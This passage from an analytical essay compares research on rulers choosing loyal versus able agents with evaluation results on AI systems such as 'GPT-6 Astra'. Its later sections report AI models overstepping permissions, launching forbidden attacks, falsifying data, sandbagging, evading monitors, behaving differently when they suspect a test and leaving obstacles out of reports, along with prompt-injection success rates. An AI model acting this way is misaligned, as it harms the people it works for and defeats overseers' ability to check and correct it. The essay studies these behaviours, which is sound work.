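When Mattingly allows for age, decade and other differences between officers, the gaps shrink to 15, 9 and 24 percentage points. Ties clearly help, but combat experience, one of his measures of competence, helps more, so China's leaders do not seem to have been looking for officers who were loyal but mediocre.

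He also finds that the balance shifts with the type of threat. He identifies two periods of domestic threat, one around the protests and leadership splits of 1987 and 1989 and another in 2012, when the politician Bo Xilai was openly campaigning for power. In those periods, 39% of the generals on the Central Committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21% at other times. During the tension with the United States over Taiwan in the late 1990s, 23% of the generals on the committee had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6% at other times. One possible reason is that a domestic rival can offer a general a good post, while a foreign enemy usually can't.

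This result rests on only two domestic threats and one foreign one. The domestic threat of 2012 coincided with Xi's arrival in power, and a new leader might promote people he knows even if nobody is threatening him. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced Mattingly's main results from his data. But when they used other methods to decide which periods counted as domestic threats, the results changed substantially, and some changed sign. The results for foreign threats were steadier in direction but varied in size. Mattingly has published a reply.

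Appointments also depend on how much power a leader has. Ties to Deng Xiaoping and Xi predicted Central Committee membership while each was in charge, but ties to Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao were not a reliable predictor. Mattingly notes that Jiang and Hu each had to share power with a predecessor, and that Jiang remained head of the military for nearly two years after he retired as party leader. Hu may have wanted loyal generals as much as Xi did but been unable to appoint them.

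Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, studied the leaders of China's provinces, from whom the party draws its top politicians. An earlier version, *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* (Kudamatsu, Jia and Seim), covers 1993 to 2009. It measures performance by the province's economic growth, and connections by whether the leader had worked in the same branch of government as a top politician.

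If top politicians accepted weaker performance in exchange for loyalty, growth should matter less for the promotion of connected officials than of unconnected ones. Jia and colleagues found that connections and performance are complements, meaning each counts for more when an official also has the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra point of growth raises an unconnected official's chance of promotion by 1 percentage point and a connected official's by 6. The connected official then has much more to gain from governing well.

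Jia and colleagues suggest that connections make junior officials loyal, so top politicians can promote able ones without fear of losing their own posts. They also report evidence that the system does not put talented people in the wrong jobs. On this reading, able people are dangerous only if the ruler has no hold over them. But the results could have other explanations. A politician who has worked with an official may be better at judging whether the official's province grew because of skill or luck, and so pay more attention to its growth. The politician may also send money to the province, which would make the official look more competent than he is.

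Leaders may also look for different qualities at different levels of government. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, argue that economic performance should count for more in promotions at lower levels, where able officials are too junior to challenge the leadership. The country then gets competent local government, and few potentially disloyal people reach the top.

### Poor students in the secret police

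The best evidence of a government using less able people comes from Argentina. For *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel collected the records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the country's military academy between 1947 and 1975. Between 1975 and 1983, 152 of these officers served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit central to the abduction and killing of thousands of people.

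They measured ability by class rank at graduation, which the academy recorded years before anyone joined the battalion. An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he had graduated at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he had graduated at the bottom. We calculate from their simplest model that about two thirds of the battalion's officers came from the bottom half of their classes. Class rank is still a weak guide to who joined, since more than nine out of ten officers at the very bottom did not.

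Scharpf and Gläßel explain this pattern by the officers' career prospects. The army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over for promotion. Officers with poor grades seldom got the advanced training that led to higher ranks, and without it they also had poor prospects in civilian life. Work in the secret police was harrowing and carried a stigma, so officers with good prospects had little reason to do it, but those with poor prospects could use it to show their commitment.

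The records support several steps of this account. Officers with poor grades were less likely to receive advanced training and more likely to retire. Officers who joined the battalion served 16 months longer on average, and retired at higher ranks, than officers of the same year and similar class rank who did not join. New members with poor grades were more likely to start in the department that carried out abductions, where Scharpf and Gläßel think the regime most needed loyalty.

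These findings fit the idea that people with poor alternatives are more willing to do a ruler's dirty work. They do not show that the regime turned able officers away because it distrusted them. Officers could apply to join the battalion, and the general staff chose among them, but the records show only who served, not who applied. If few able officers applied, the battalion would have looked much the same even if the general staff had always chosen the best applicant.

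Elsewhere in the army, cadets at the top of their class were much more likely to become generals, so the ablest officers tended to reach the posts from which they could most easily stage a coup. The army had already overthrown several elected governments. A ruler who mainly feared able subordinates would not have promoted officers this way, though in Argentina the generals were also the rulers. Argentina is therefore better evidence about whom a regime uses for repression than about how it chooses its advisers.

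### What favouring loyalists costs

*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) measures the effects of patronage in the British colonies. It uses personnel and budget records from 1854 to 1966 to separate the effect of the appointee from the effect of the job. When governors were appointed through patronage, those with connections to their superior were more likely to be promoted to colonies that paid higher salaries. Once there, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less.

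Both gaps disappeared after the government abolished patronage appointments. If connected governors raised less revenue only because they were less able or were sent to difficult colonies, we might expect their poor results to continue after the reform. Xu concludes that patronage distorted who got which job and also gave favoured governors less reason to perform well. Some of the harm therefore comes from reduced effort, since even an able governor may work less hard if his patron will promote him anyway.

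Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, finds that countries that had more patronage governors are less able to raise taxes today. But revenue is an imperfect measure of good government, especially in a colony, where a governor who raised less money served the Colonial Office worse but may not have seemed worse to the people he taxed.

The Pendleton Act of 1883, which reformed the US civil service, was based on the assumption that officials chosen on merit would do better than political appointees. Lewis (2007) tested this in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, using the scores that George W. Bush's administration gave to federal programmes. Good Authority reports that programmes run by career officials scored higher than those run by political appointees. Career officials often know their agency and its subject well because they have worked their way up.

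A president can appoint someone for expertise as well as for loyalty, so comparing all appointees with all career officials may hide any harm patronage does to performance. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) therefore looks separately at appointees from the president's campaign or party. Across 1,016 programmes, those run by campaign or party appointees had lower performance scores than those run by other appointees or by career officials.

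In his *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"* (2011), Lewis discusses three difficulties with the data: some is missing, the choice of manager may depend on how well a programme is already doing, and appointees may want some programmes to fail. If a president sends trusted people to fix troubled programmes, those programmes' scores will be low even if the new managers do well. A low score may also be a sign of loyalty, if the president doesn't want the programme and the appointee lets it fail.

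*Subnational Appointments in Authoritarian Regimes* (Reuter and Robertson, 2012) examines how the Kremlin chose Russia's regional governors after it took control of their appointments in the mid-2000s. Martin, in *Moscow Must Pay*, cites the study as evidence that the Kremlin prioritized governors who could deliver votes for it and its party, United Russia. Vladimir Chub, who had governed Rostov since 1991, won his last direct election, in 2001, with 79% of the vote.

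Rochlitz (2016), who also used data on governors' appointments, argues that this policy does serious long-term economic harm. A regime that needs to win elections may keep outdated and inefficient industries alive for political reasons. But delivering votes takes skill, so a governor like Chub may be highly competent at the task the Kremlin cares about most. If so, the Kremlin is trading one kind of competence for another. We also cannot tell from the votes whether the governor would stay loyal in a crisis.

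The harm from favouring loyalty may be clearest in war. Mattingly cites Risa Brooks's research showing that Egypt's army fought better once political conflict inside the regime had eased, and Caitlin Talmadge's argument that measures to prevent coups make armies worse at fighting. These measures include more than the choice of officers, so we cannot tell from poor results in battle how much harm the appointments did.

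### When loyalty improves the work

An official who shares the government's aims may also do better work. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) studied US federal officials who manage government contracts. Presidents replace many political appointees when they take office, but civil servants mostly stay, so a Democratic contract officer may work for a Republican president and then for a Democratic one.

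Spenkuch and colleagues compared the same officer's contracts under presidents of each party. When the officer and president were from opposite parties, delays were longer and cost overruns were 8% higher than the average overrun. If contracts normally ran 10% over budget, for example, these contracts would run about 10.8% over.

An officer's skill does not change on inauguration day, so differences in ability cannot easily explain this result. Spenkuch and colleagues attribute it to morale, since officers who disagree with the administration seem less motivated. They could not observe motivation directly, and a new administration may also change what an office buys and how.

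In the basic model of delegation, a biased official works as well as an unbiased one but pursues the wrong goal. These findings suggest that he may also work less hard. A ruler who picks an ally over a slightly abler opponent may therefore get better work as well as safety. British colonial governors with connections, by contrast, raised less revenue. This may be because a contract officer who agrees with the president still has to earn his next promotion, while a governor could rely on a friend in London instead.

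Decarolis and colleagues found that competence also improves contracts. Because good offices may get easier contracts, the researchers used deaths among certain types of employees, which changed an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its work. Comparisons of loyalists with experts therefore show only the combined effect of competence and loyalty. An ally who is much less able than an opponent will probably do worse, but one who is nearly as able may do better.

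### Why competence and loyalty are hard to measure

Researchers can seldom observe either competence or loyalty, so they use stand-ins, which may reflect other things as well.

| Study | Stand-in for competence | Stand-in for loyalty | What else the stand-in for loyalty may reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharpf and Gläßel | Class rank at the academy | Service in the secret police | A lack of other prospects |
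| Mattingly | Training and combat experience | Posts in the same region as a leader | The leader's knowledge of the officer's ability |
| Jia and colleagues | The province's economic growth | Past work in the same branch as a top politician | Help from the politician |
| Xu | Revenue and investment | Connection to the superior | Simple favouritism |
| Gallo and Lewis | Programme scores | Work for the campaign or party | Less experience of the agency |
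| Spenkuch and colleagues | None, because they compare each officer with himself | Sharing the president's politics | Agreement with the policy, not with the president |

Growth, revenue and programme scores can be measured only after an appointment, and they reflect effort, luck and resources as well as ability. Class rank is available earlier, but people who did well at a military academy may not be good at judging a harvest or detecting a plot. In Argentina, academic work and military leadership made up about 80% of a cadet's grade, and the rest came from athletics and his disciplinary record. Some cadets may therefore have ranked near the bottom because they were rebellious, not because they lacked ability, and a ruler looking for obedience would not want them.

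Connections are an especially ambiguous measure of loyalty. In Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu points out that patronage may help a superior choose loyal subordinates and may also give him better information. Xi may promote an officer he knows from Fujian because he trusts him or because he knows the officer is good at his job. Most studies of promotion cannot separate these two reasons.

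A long career does not prove loyalty either. Sudduth finds in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators are more likely to remove rivals when those rivals are temporarily less able to stage a coup. A general may therefore keep his post because he is too dangerous to dismiss, and lose it when he becomes weaker. If researchers counted him as loyal while he kept his post and disloyal once he lost it, they would be measuring his power.

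China's recent purges are hard to interpret for the same reason. A commentary in War on the Rocks reports that China has purged 43 generals and admirals since July 2023, including 29 senior operational commanders. If this removed some of the military's most experienced officers, Xi may have sacrificed competence for loyalty. But we can't tell from these numbers whether the officers were disloyal or corrupt, or how able their replacements are.

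Historical anecdotes have a different problem, which is that people choose memorable ones. An officer in the Greek military police said of recruitment, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." Scharpf and Gläßel found similar descriptions of secret police in several other countries, including Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union, but they caution that nobody knows whether less qualified people dominated those forces. Writers are more likely to mention a stupid secret policeman than a clever one, and officials may seem less able than they were because their regime fell.

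### Do able agents betray more?

The claim that able agents are more likely to betray their rulers is the least tested of the three, and the theories of the vizier and the palace coup depend on it. Scharpf and Gläßel note that researchers have not systematically tested the mechanisms in these theories because the mechanisms' parts are so hard to measure.

Promotion records alone cannot fill the gap. Mattingly notes that Chinese military leaders have never attempted a coup to bring down the Communist regime, so his data contain no such coups. The officers he studied might have stayed loyal because political leaders chose them well, because political commissars (party officials who serve alongside commanders) were watching them, or because they never wanted to rebel. These explanations have different implications for how safe it is to promote able people.

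Even a complete list of traitors could understate the danger of appointing able officers, especially if rulers manage that danger well. Suppose half of a country's able officers would betray the ruler if they had a command, but only a fifth of its mediocre ones would. She gives commands to able officers only if she has known them for years, and just a tenth of those would betray her. She appoints mediocre officers without checking them. The records would then show able commanders betraying her half as often as mediocre ones, although able officers in general are more likely to betray her if given a command.

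Some of the most direct evidence comes from Argentina. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), Gläßel and Scharpf argue in *Making a Career in Dictatorship* that officers who fear their careers are stalling may become a dictator's most brutal agents or help to overthrow him. The book uses records of thousands of officers, including their early-career performance.

Matthews, a political scientist who reviewed the book, explains that officers with poor records join coups when they have no way to advance, while those with good records join when the regime regularly promotes more brutal colleagues ahead of them. He admires the Argentine data but is less convinced that the argument holds for Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the Gambia, where Gläßel and Scharpf had less detailed records.

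If this account of Argentina is right, an officer's loyalty depends on whether the regime gives him the career he thinks he deserves. Ability alone does not make him disloyal, and a mediocre officer may be dangerous too. This is closer to the theories about outside options than to the model of the bribed vizier. It also shows a risk of filling the secret police with poor students and rewarding them well, since their more capable colleagues may resent it enough to rebel.

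A ruler could respond by giving able officers better jobs. Hertie School's *Christian Gläßel explores trade-offs in officer command assignments* describes a study of how Argentina's last dictatorship assigned commands. Gläßel and his co-authors assume that capable commanders are the most likely to rebel. They argue that the regime could still use such commanders if it gave the most desirable commands to the officers most likely to feel aggrieved. The attractive postings were, in effect, an agency rent that the regime gave up instead of settling for less able officers.

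For a convincing test, researchers would need to measure officers' ability before they received a command, and some commands would have to be assigned on a basis other than trust, such as a fixed rotation. Researchers could then compare how often able and mediocre officers joined plots when they had similar opportunities. They would also need to count officers who stood aside in a crisis. Failed plots would be harder to count, because a ruler may invent one as an excuse for a purge, and the plotters nobody caught may have been the most able.

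## Do the models' assumptions hold for AI systems?

Researchers can use AI systems to test whether more competent agents betray more often, which they can hardly do with army officers. A developer can measure a system's ability in advance, put it in the same tempting situation thousands of times, and repeat the test with a weaker system. The results apply to theories of rulers and advisers only where their assumptions hold for both software and people.

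The AI systems are mostly large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then train further to do tasks, often with little supervision, such as writing code or using websites. Some researchers think the theory of delegation fits them well. Kolt (2026) analyses them in *Governing AI Agents* using the economics of principals and agents and the law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting aims arise both when people delegate to language models and when language models delegate to one another.

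Models of rulers and viziers assume more than hidden information and conflicting aims. The table gives our own judgement of seven assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it matters most | Does it hold for AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains from betrayal | Bribes and coups | Unknown |
| Pay and punishment move him | Deterrence, outside options | Mostly fails, as far as anyone knows |
| The principal can choose his competence | The choice of a mediocre vizier | Partly holds |
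| His disposition is fixed when she hires him | The ally principle | Fails, because training changes it, though imperfectly |
| The principal knows his bias | The basic model of delegation | Fails |
| Agents are separate individuals | Second advisers and inspectors | Often fails |
| There is one principal | Nearly all the models | Usually fails |

### What an AI system might gain

In these models, a disloyal agent wants something for itself, such as gold or the throne. Nobody knows whether an AI system wants anything in that sense, though its conduct gives some clues. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misconduct in coding work to overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat whatever is not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra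 to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra found a secret key and used it to read messages without asking.

This behavior is closer to a public servant getting around rules to do his job than to treason. OpenAI grades misconduct from 0 to 4 and reserves 4 for acts that are part of a broader plan. The only cases it reports at that level are false alarms and staged tests. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* is more pessimistic, citing recent evidence that language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people.

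If an AI system's only motive is to finish its task, an enemy has nothing to bribe it with. But the principal can accidentally tempt it to break the rules by setting a task that it cannot finish within them.

### Pay, punishment and training

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, expect AI systems to work for people by default, without a wage. They think this would make little difference to the principal-agent models, since something else the system cares about, such as computing power, could replace the wage. An agency rent would then be extra computing power that the system could use for its own purposes.

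The suggestion works only if the system values computing power or its own survival. A minister caught cheating loses his wage, but a system that values neither has nothing to lose, so even certain detection would not deter it. It also has no rival employer to go to. In Zakharov's model, a subordinate without alternatives fights hard for his ruler because he wants to keep his post, a motive the system may not share.

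Developers use rewards and penalties in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which they score a system's attempts and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. These rewards and penalties change the system itself, whereas wages and fines give a minister a reason to behave differently without changing his character.

Some AI systems do take account of how people will judge them. OpenAI finds that Astra sometimes reasons in writing about how someone will grade or monitor its work. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write much less. So monitoring can change how an AI system behaves, but not always in the way the principal hopes.

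Unlike the rulers in the models, an AI developer can also use training to work directly on an agent's disposition to be loyal. OpenAI trained Astra on many examples of how its written rules of conduct apply, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. If such training works, a developer can make a system more able and more loyal at the same time.

Graders can penalise only the misconduct they notice. Suppose a system oversteps in 10% of its tasks and the graders notice four fifths of these cases. If training removes every kind of misconduct they notice, the system will still overstep in 2% of tasks, but the graders will record none. The developer, like a ruler whose minister has so far been offered only small bribes, then can't tell from a clean record whether the agent is loyal. Herrmann and colleagues criticise the classic models of delegation for assuming that the principal knows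 the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI.

### Choosing how able the agent should be

The models' assumption that a ruler can choose how able his agent is fits AI better than it fits a royal court. A ruler who wants a vizier of middling ability has to find one, whereas a developer can build systems of different abilities for customers to choose among. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, came in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna.

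But a system with useful abilities often has dangerous ones too. One that is good at finding security flaws can help to repair them or exploit them. A customer who chooses a weaker system is also at a disadvantage if competitors choose stronger ones. And the principal may misjudge how capable her chosen system is, because a system can hide its ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted to do so, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing.

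The principal can also keep the capable system and restrict its resources, as McMahon and Slantchev's ruler does when she cuts her general's budget. She can withhold information from it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that this limits both the good an aligned AI can do and the harm a misaligned one can do. Or she can run the system in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the outside. Unlike a general, who cannot raise his own budget, a system skilled at breaking into networks may be able to escape this restriction.

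### Copies

Developers can run many copies of the same system, which undermines the advice to set agents to watch one another. Suppose a ruler has two advisers, each of whom would lie to her in 20% of crises. If they decide independently, both lie in only 4% of crises. If they are copies that reason in the same way from the same evidence, both lie in 20%, so the second adviser gives her no extra protection. A system assigned to inspect a copy of itself might also excuse that copy's misconduct without being bribed.

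Copies given different instructions may still behave differently and may also compete. Carlier and Davidson point out that copying an AI system is much easier than training another human worker, so competition could keep agency rents low. That depends on the copies not cooperating.

AI agents sometimes cooperate with each other. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since then, OpenAI has studied how agents with separate tasks find each other and coordinate. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at similar problems, 43% included speculation about other agents and about contacting them. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases.

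Being able to copy an AI system makes it much easier for the principal to test its loyalty. A developer can stage the same temptation 10,000 times with copies of the system it plans to release, whereas a ruler cannot find out how her minister would behave in a coup without risking one.

### More than one principal

An AI system may answer to its developer, the company that deploys it and the person using it, and these principals may want different things. Phelps and Ranson make this point in a comment under Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019); the comment quotes the abstract of their 2023 paper *Of Models and Tin-Men*. They argue that designers and agents do not correspond one to one, so a system that has learned its designer's values can still clash with the person it works for. In their simple online shopping task, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's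 objectives. GPT-4 held more rigidly to its earlier training, while GPT-3.5 responded with more nuance to changes in who knew what. Loyalty to one principal can therefore keep a system from serving another well.

An outsider can also try to take the principal's place by hiding instructions in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI security, estimated that such attacks succeed within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, according to OpenAI. Astra was harder to attack successfully even though it is the more capable system, whereas a more capable adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model is easier to bribe. One reason may be that the attacker has to fool the system instead of paying it. OpenAI had also trained Astra specifically to resist such attacks.

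### Who bears the loss

A dictator who picks a mediocre loyalist protects herself at the expense of her subjects, who get worse government and may gain nothing from her survival. If the public is the principal, choosing loyalty over competence can protect the public, because the people who give up better service are also the ones betrayal would hurt.

Suppose that choosing an able agent over a mediocre one adds 10 to what society produces but raises the chance of betrayal by 10 percentage points. A ruler collects 4 of the 10 in taxes and would lose 200 if betrayed, while her subjects would do equally well under her successor. Now suppose the agent is an AI system, and society would lose 200 if it betrayed the company that deploys it. The company would collect 6 of the 10 and bear 50 of the 200.

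| Who decides | Own gain from the able agent | Own expected loss | Decision | What the able agent would mean for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 4 | 20 | Refuses | A gain of 6 |
| Public | 10 | 20 | Refuses | Nobody else is affected |
| Company | 6 | 5 | Accepts | A loss of 11 |

The ruler is too cautious from her subjects' point of view, and the company is not cautious enough. Carlier and Davidson describe a similar case, in which competition, perhaps during a war, makes it worthwhile for a principal to delegate to a risky system even though humanity as a whole can expect to lose. The public's preference for loyal systems also protects it only if the systems are loyal to the public, since a system perfectly loyal to a dictator would not protect her subjects.

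### Does economics show that smarter agents are safe?

Robin Hanson doubts that the theory of delegation gives any reason to fear very able AI. He was replying to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as fewer complaints to the police, at the expense of what people care about. In this scenario, some systems come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control.

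Hanson took this to mean that agency problems would grow so fast with ability that people would end up worse off than before. He finds it more plausible that when agents do twice as much, their rents and the principal's losses also roughly double, which leaves the principal better off overall. He writes that researchers have identified many things that make agency harder, such as hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate, but have not found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Most of the models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are typically modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would do worse with abler ones.

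Smarter agents can be worse for the ruler in some political models, so the claim that nobody has found this is too strong. In Egorov and Sonin's 2011 model, an able vizier is more likely to bring down the dictator than a dull one on the same pay. But these models do not show that losses grow without limit, because a ruler who understands the danger can refuse to hire a vizier and rule alone. A vizier's ability can ruin her only if she fails to see the danger or cannot refuse to hire him.

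Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, responded to the example of the child monarch with historical cases. Richard III was supposed to be the protector of Edward V of England but deposed him. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists study settings where strong institutions punish serious abuses, so we can learn little from their results about an agent whom nobody can punish.

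A commenter objected that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too, so a list of deposed child rulers cannot show that a gap in ability makes things worse. That would require evidence that child rulers fell more often than adult ones. Another commenter pointed out that a model in which both sides are perfectly rational cannot show what happens when one is much smarter than the other, so the absence of a finding may just mean that nobody has looked.

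Carlier and Davidson looked for papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's, and asked several economists who study contracts. They found only two. They also conclude that Hanson's argument does not address Christiano's scenario, because the scenario does not need large agency rents. Ordinary rents would let AI systems build up resources, and the harm would come later from how they used them. The theory covers how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what he does with the money afterwards.

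Modest rents could still shift power. Suppose people own wealth of 100, which stays constant because they spend all their income. AI systems extract a rent of 1 a year, which is too small to cause concern in any single year. If the systems save all of it and earn 5% interest, they will own slightly more than people do after 37 years.

The example assumes that AI systems earn rents and can keep them. The first version of Carlier and Davidson's essay presented some rents as inevitable. The researcher Wei Dai objected that competition between agents might remove them. Carlier and Davidson accepted the correction and now say only that AI agents could earn rents. They think new models could help estimate how large these rents are, which would depend on the task, the competition and how well people can monitor the work.

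Carlier and Davidson are less hopeful about using models of delegation to predict accidents, in which an AI system does something catastrophic that its principal never thought of. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that reverses the acidification of the oceans, as instructed, but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Most models rule out this kind of accident because they assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. A few models do allow for an unaware principal, but Carlier and Davidson think that these models' conclusions follow too directly from their assumptions to teach us much.

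Hanson disagreed, replying that people can criticise any theory for depending on its assumptions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow quickly from their assumptions. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied has to argue for that view. That is a fair demand, but a gap in the literature is not evidence of safety.

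The two sides also differ on whether people would notice in time that they could not hold AI systems to their agreements. Carlier and Davidson suggest that people would soon realise this and stop using the systems. A commenter thought this assumed part of what was in dispute. A dictator stops trusting a treacherous vizier once she has found him out, but by then she may have lost the throne. In a footnote, Carlier and Davidson say that guards who killed the leaders they protected may be a closer parallel to many AI scenarios than the usual models of contracts. Models of coups and the guardianship dilemma study such cases. They do not rely on courts to enforce agreements, but they still assume that the ruler knows what her general could do.

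### Do more capable systems obey less?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The table compares how often the two systems misbehaved in six tests. OpenAI ran the first four, without its usual safeguards. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the fifth, and AISI ran the last.

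| Misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a forbidden target planted as a trap | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing harm such as unauthorised purchases in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing a forbidden attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

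Astra, the more capable system, did better than Sol in five tests and much worse in one. OpenAI built the first two tests after finishing Astra's training, so it could not have trained Astra on them. It also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each system. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

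Ability does not predict misconduct within the GPT-5.6 family either. Sol is the most capable of the three versions and Luna the least, judging by their scores on a test of professional medical knowledge. In the simulated office work, Luna caused harm in 19.7% of cases, Terra in 13.5% and Sol in 18.8%.

In AISI's test, the system faced a security task that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed a forbidden attack. The attacks did no harm because nothing outside the test was real.

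Astra attacked much less often when its instructions were clear. In results from AISI that OpenAI published earlier in the month, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even though it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This looks more like an official interpreting his orders too loosely than one who has changed sides, but the owners of the attacked software would have suffered the same damage.

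AISI has also seen forbidden acts outside simulations. In 122 test runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond what it had allowed, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. Most came from a single sustained effort by one agent in late July 2026. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. Because the two systems come from different companies and were trained differently, the gap between them is weak evidence of how ability affects such behavior.

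### Separating ability from inclination

A system completes a forbidden attack only if it is inclined to try and able to succeed. Suppose three systems are equally inclined to cheat, and each does so half the time when cheating is the only way it can finish a task.

| System | Can finish honestly | Could cheat successfully | Cheats on an ordinary task | Cheats when no honest solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
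| Weak | 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Middling | 40% | 60% | 18% | 30% |
| Strong | 95% | 95% | 2.4% | 47.5% |

The strong system is equally inclined to cheat on ordinary and impossible tasks. It looks like the most trustworthy system on ordinary tasks because it seldom needs to cheat, and the least trustworthy on impossible ones because its cheating works.

AISI's result may partly reflect this effect, since its tasks were hard and a completed attack requires skill. There is separate evidence that Astra is much more skilled than Sol. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. AISI had told the systems to attack the network, so the result measures only ability. The network had no human defenders,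 and a configuration error gave the systems an easier start than AISI had intended. But Astra also carried out more forbidden attack activity of any kind in the September test, which is harder to explain by skill alone.

The planted trap supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI used some of the hardest problems it had, and Astra solved only 1.3% of them honestly, so it had almost as much to gain from cheating as Sol. Reaching the forbidden target took about as much skill as solving some of the easier problems. If Astra had been as inclined to cheat as Sol, it should have attacked at least as often, but it never did. Either training had made it less inclined to cheat, or it had recognised the trap.

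### When the system suspects a test

Astra's reasoning is more likely than that of earlier systems to mention that it may be in a test. Apollo found this in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same setting. The share rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for longest. Because of this, and because it had little time for testing, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

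Sol worked around barriers in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. The two could still be equally inclined to do so if systems always behave well in tests they recognise, Sol never recognised the test, and Astra recognised it about 70% of the time. That is higher than the rate Apollo found, but a system may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also compared the two on only those coding tasks where neither mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

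Suspecting that a situation is simulated could also make a system behave worse. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be harmed. If so, the attacks are weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But according to AISI's findings in the system card, other systems in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping.

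The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes OpenAI's reading of the system card results and suggests that some of the apparent improvement in conduct may be a warning sign. Developers might settle the question by examining Astra's reasoning, but this is harder than it was with earlier systems because Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misconduct and Astra has more control over what it writes. OpenAI also reports that Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

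Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. This evidence shows that betrayal would be harder to detect, but not that Astra is more inclined to betray anyone. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so Astra may be able to conceal only simpler kinds of misconduct. OpenAI says it relies mainly on Astra's alignment to prevent harm and uses monitoring as an additional layer. In the terms of the delegation models, OpenAI depends on Astra being loyal by disposition while becoming less able to check that loyalty.

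Outside testers face the same limit. AISI checks the records of its published ability tests by hand for cheating. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in them without being caught, but AISI would not know about any cheating that its checks missed.

OpenAI's next system did not reverse the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some monitors. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects alignment to get harder and the tests to become more misleading as systems improve.

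## What do the models predict when AI systems far exceed their overseers?

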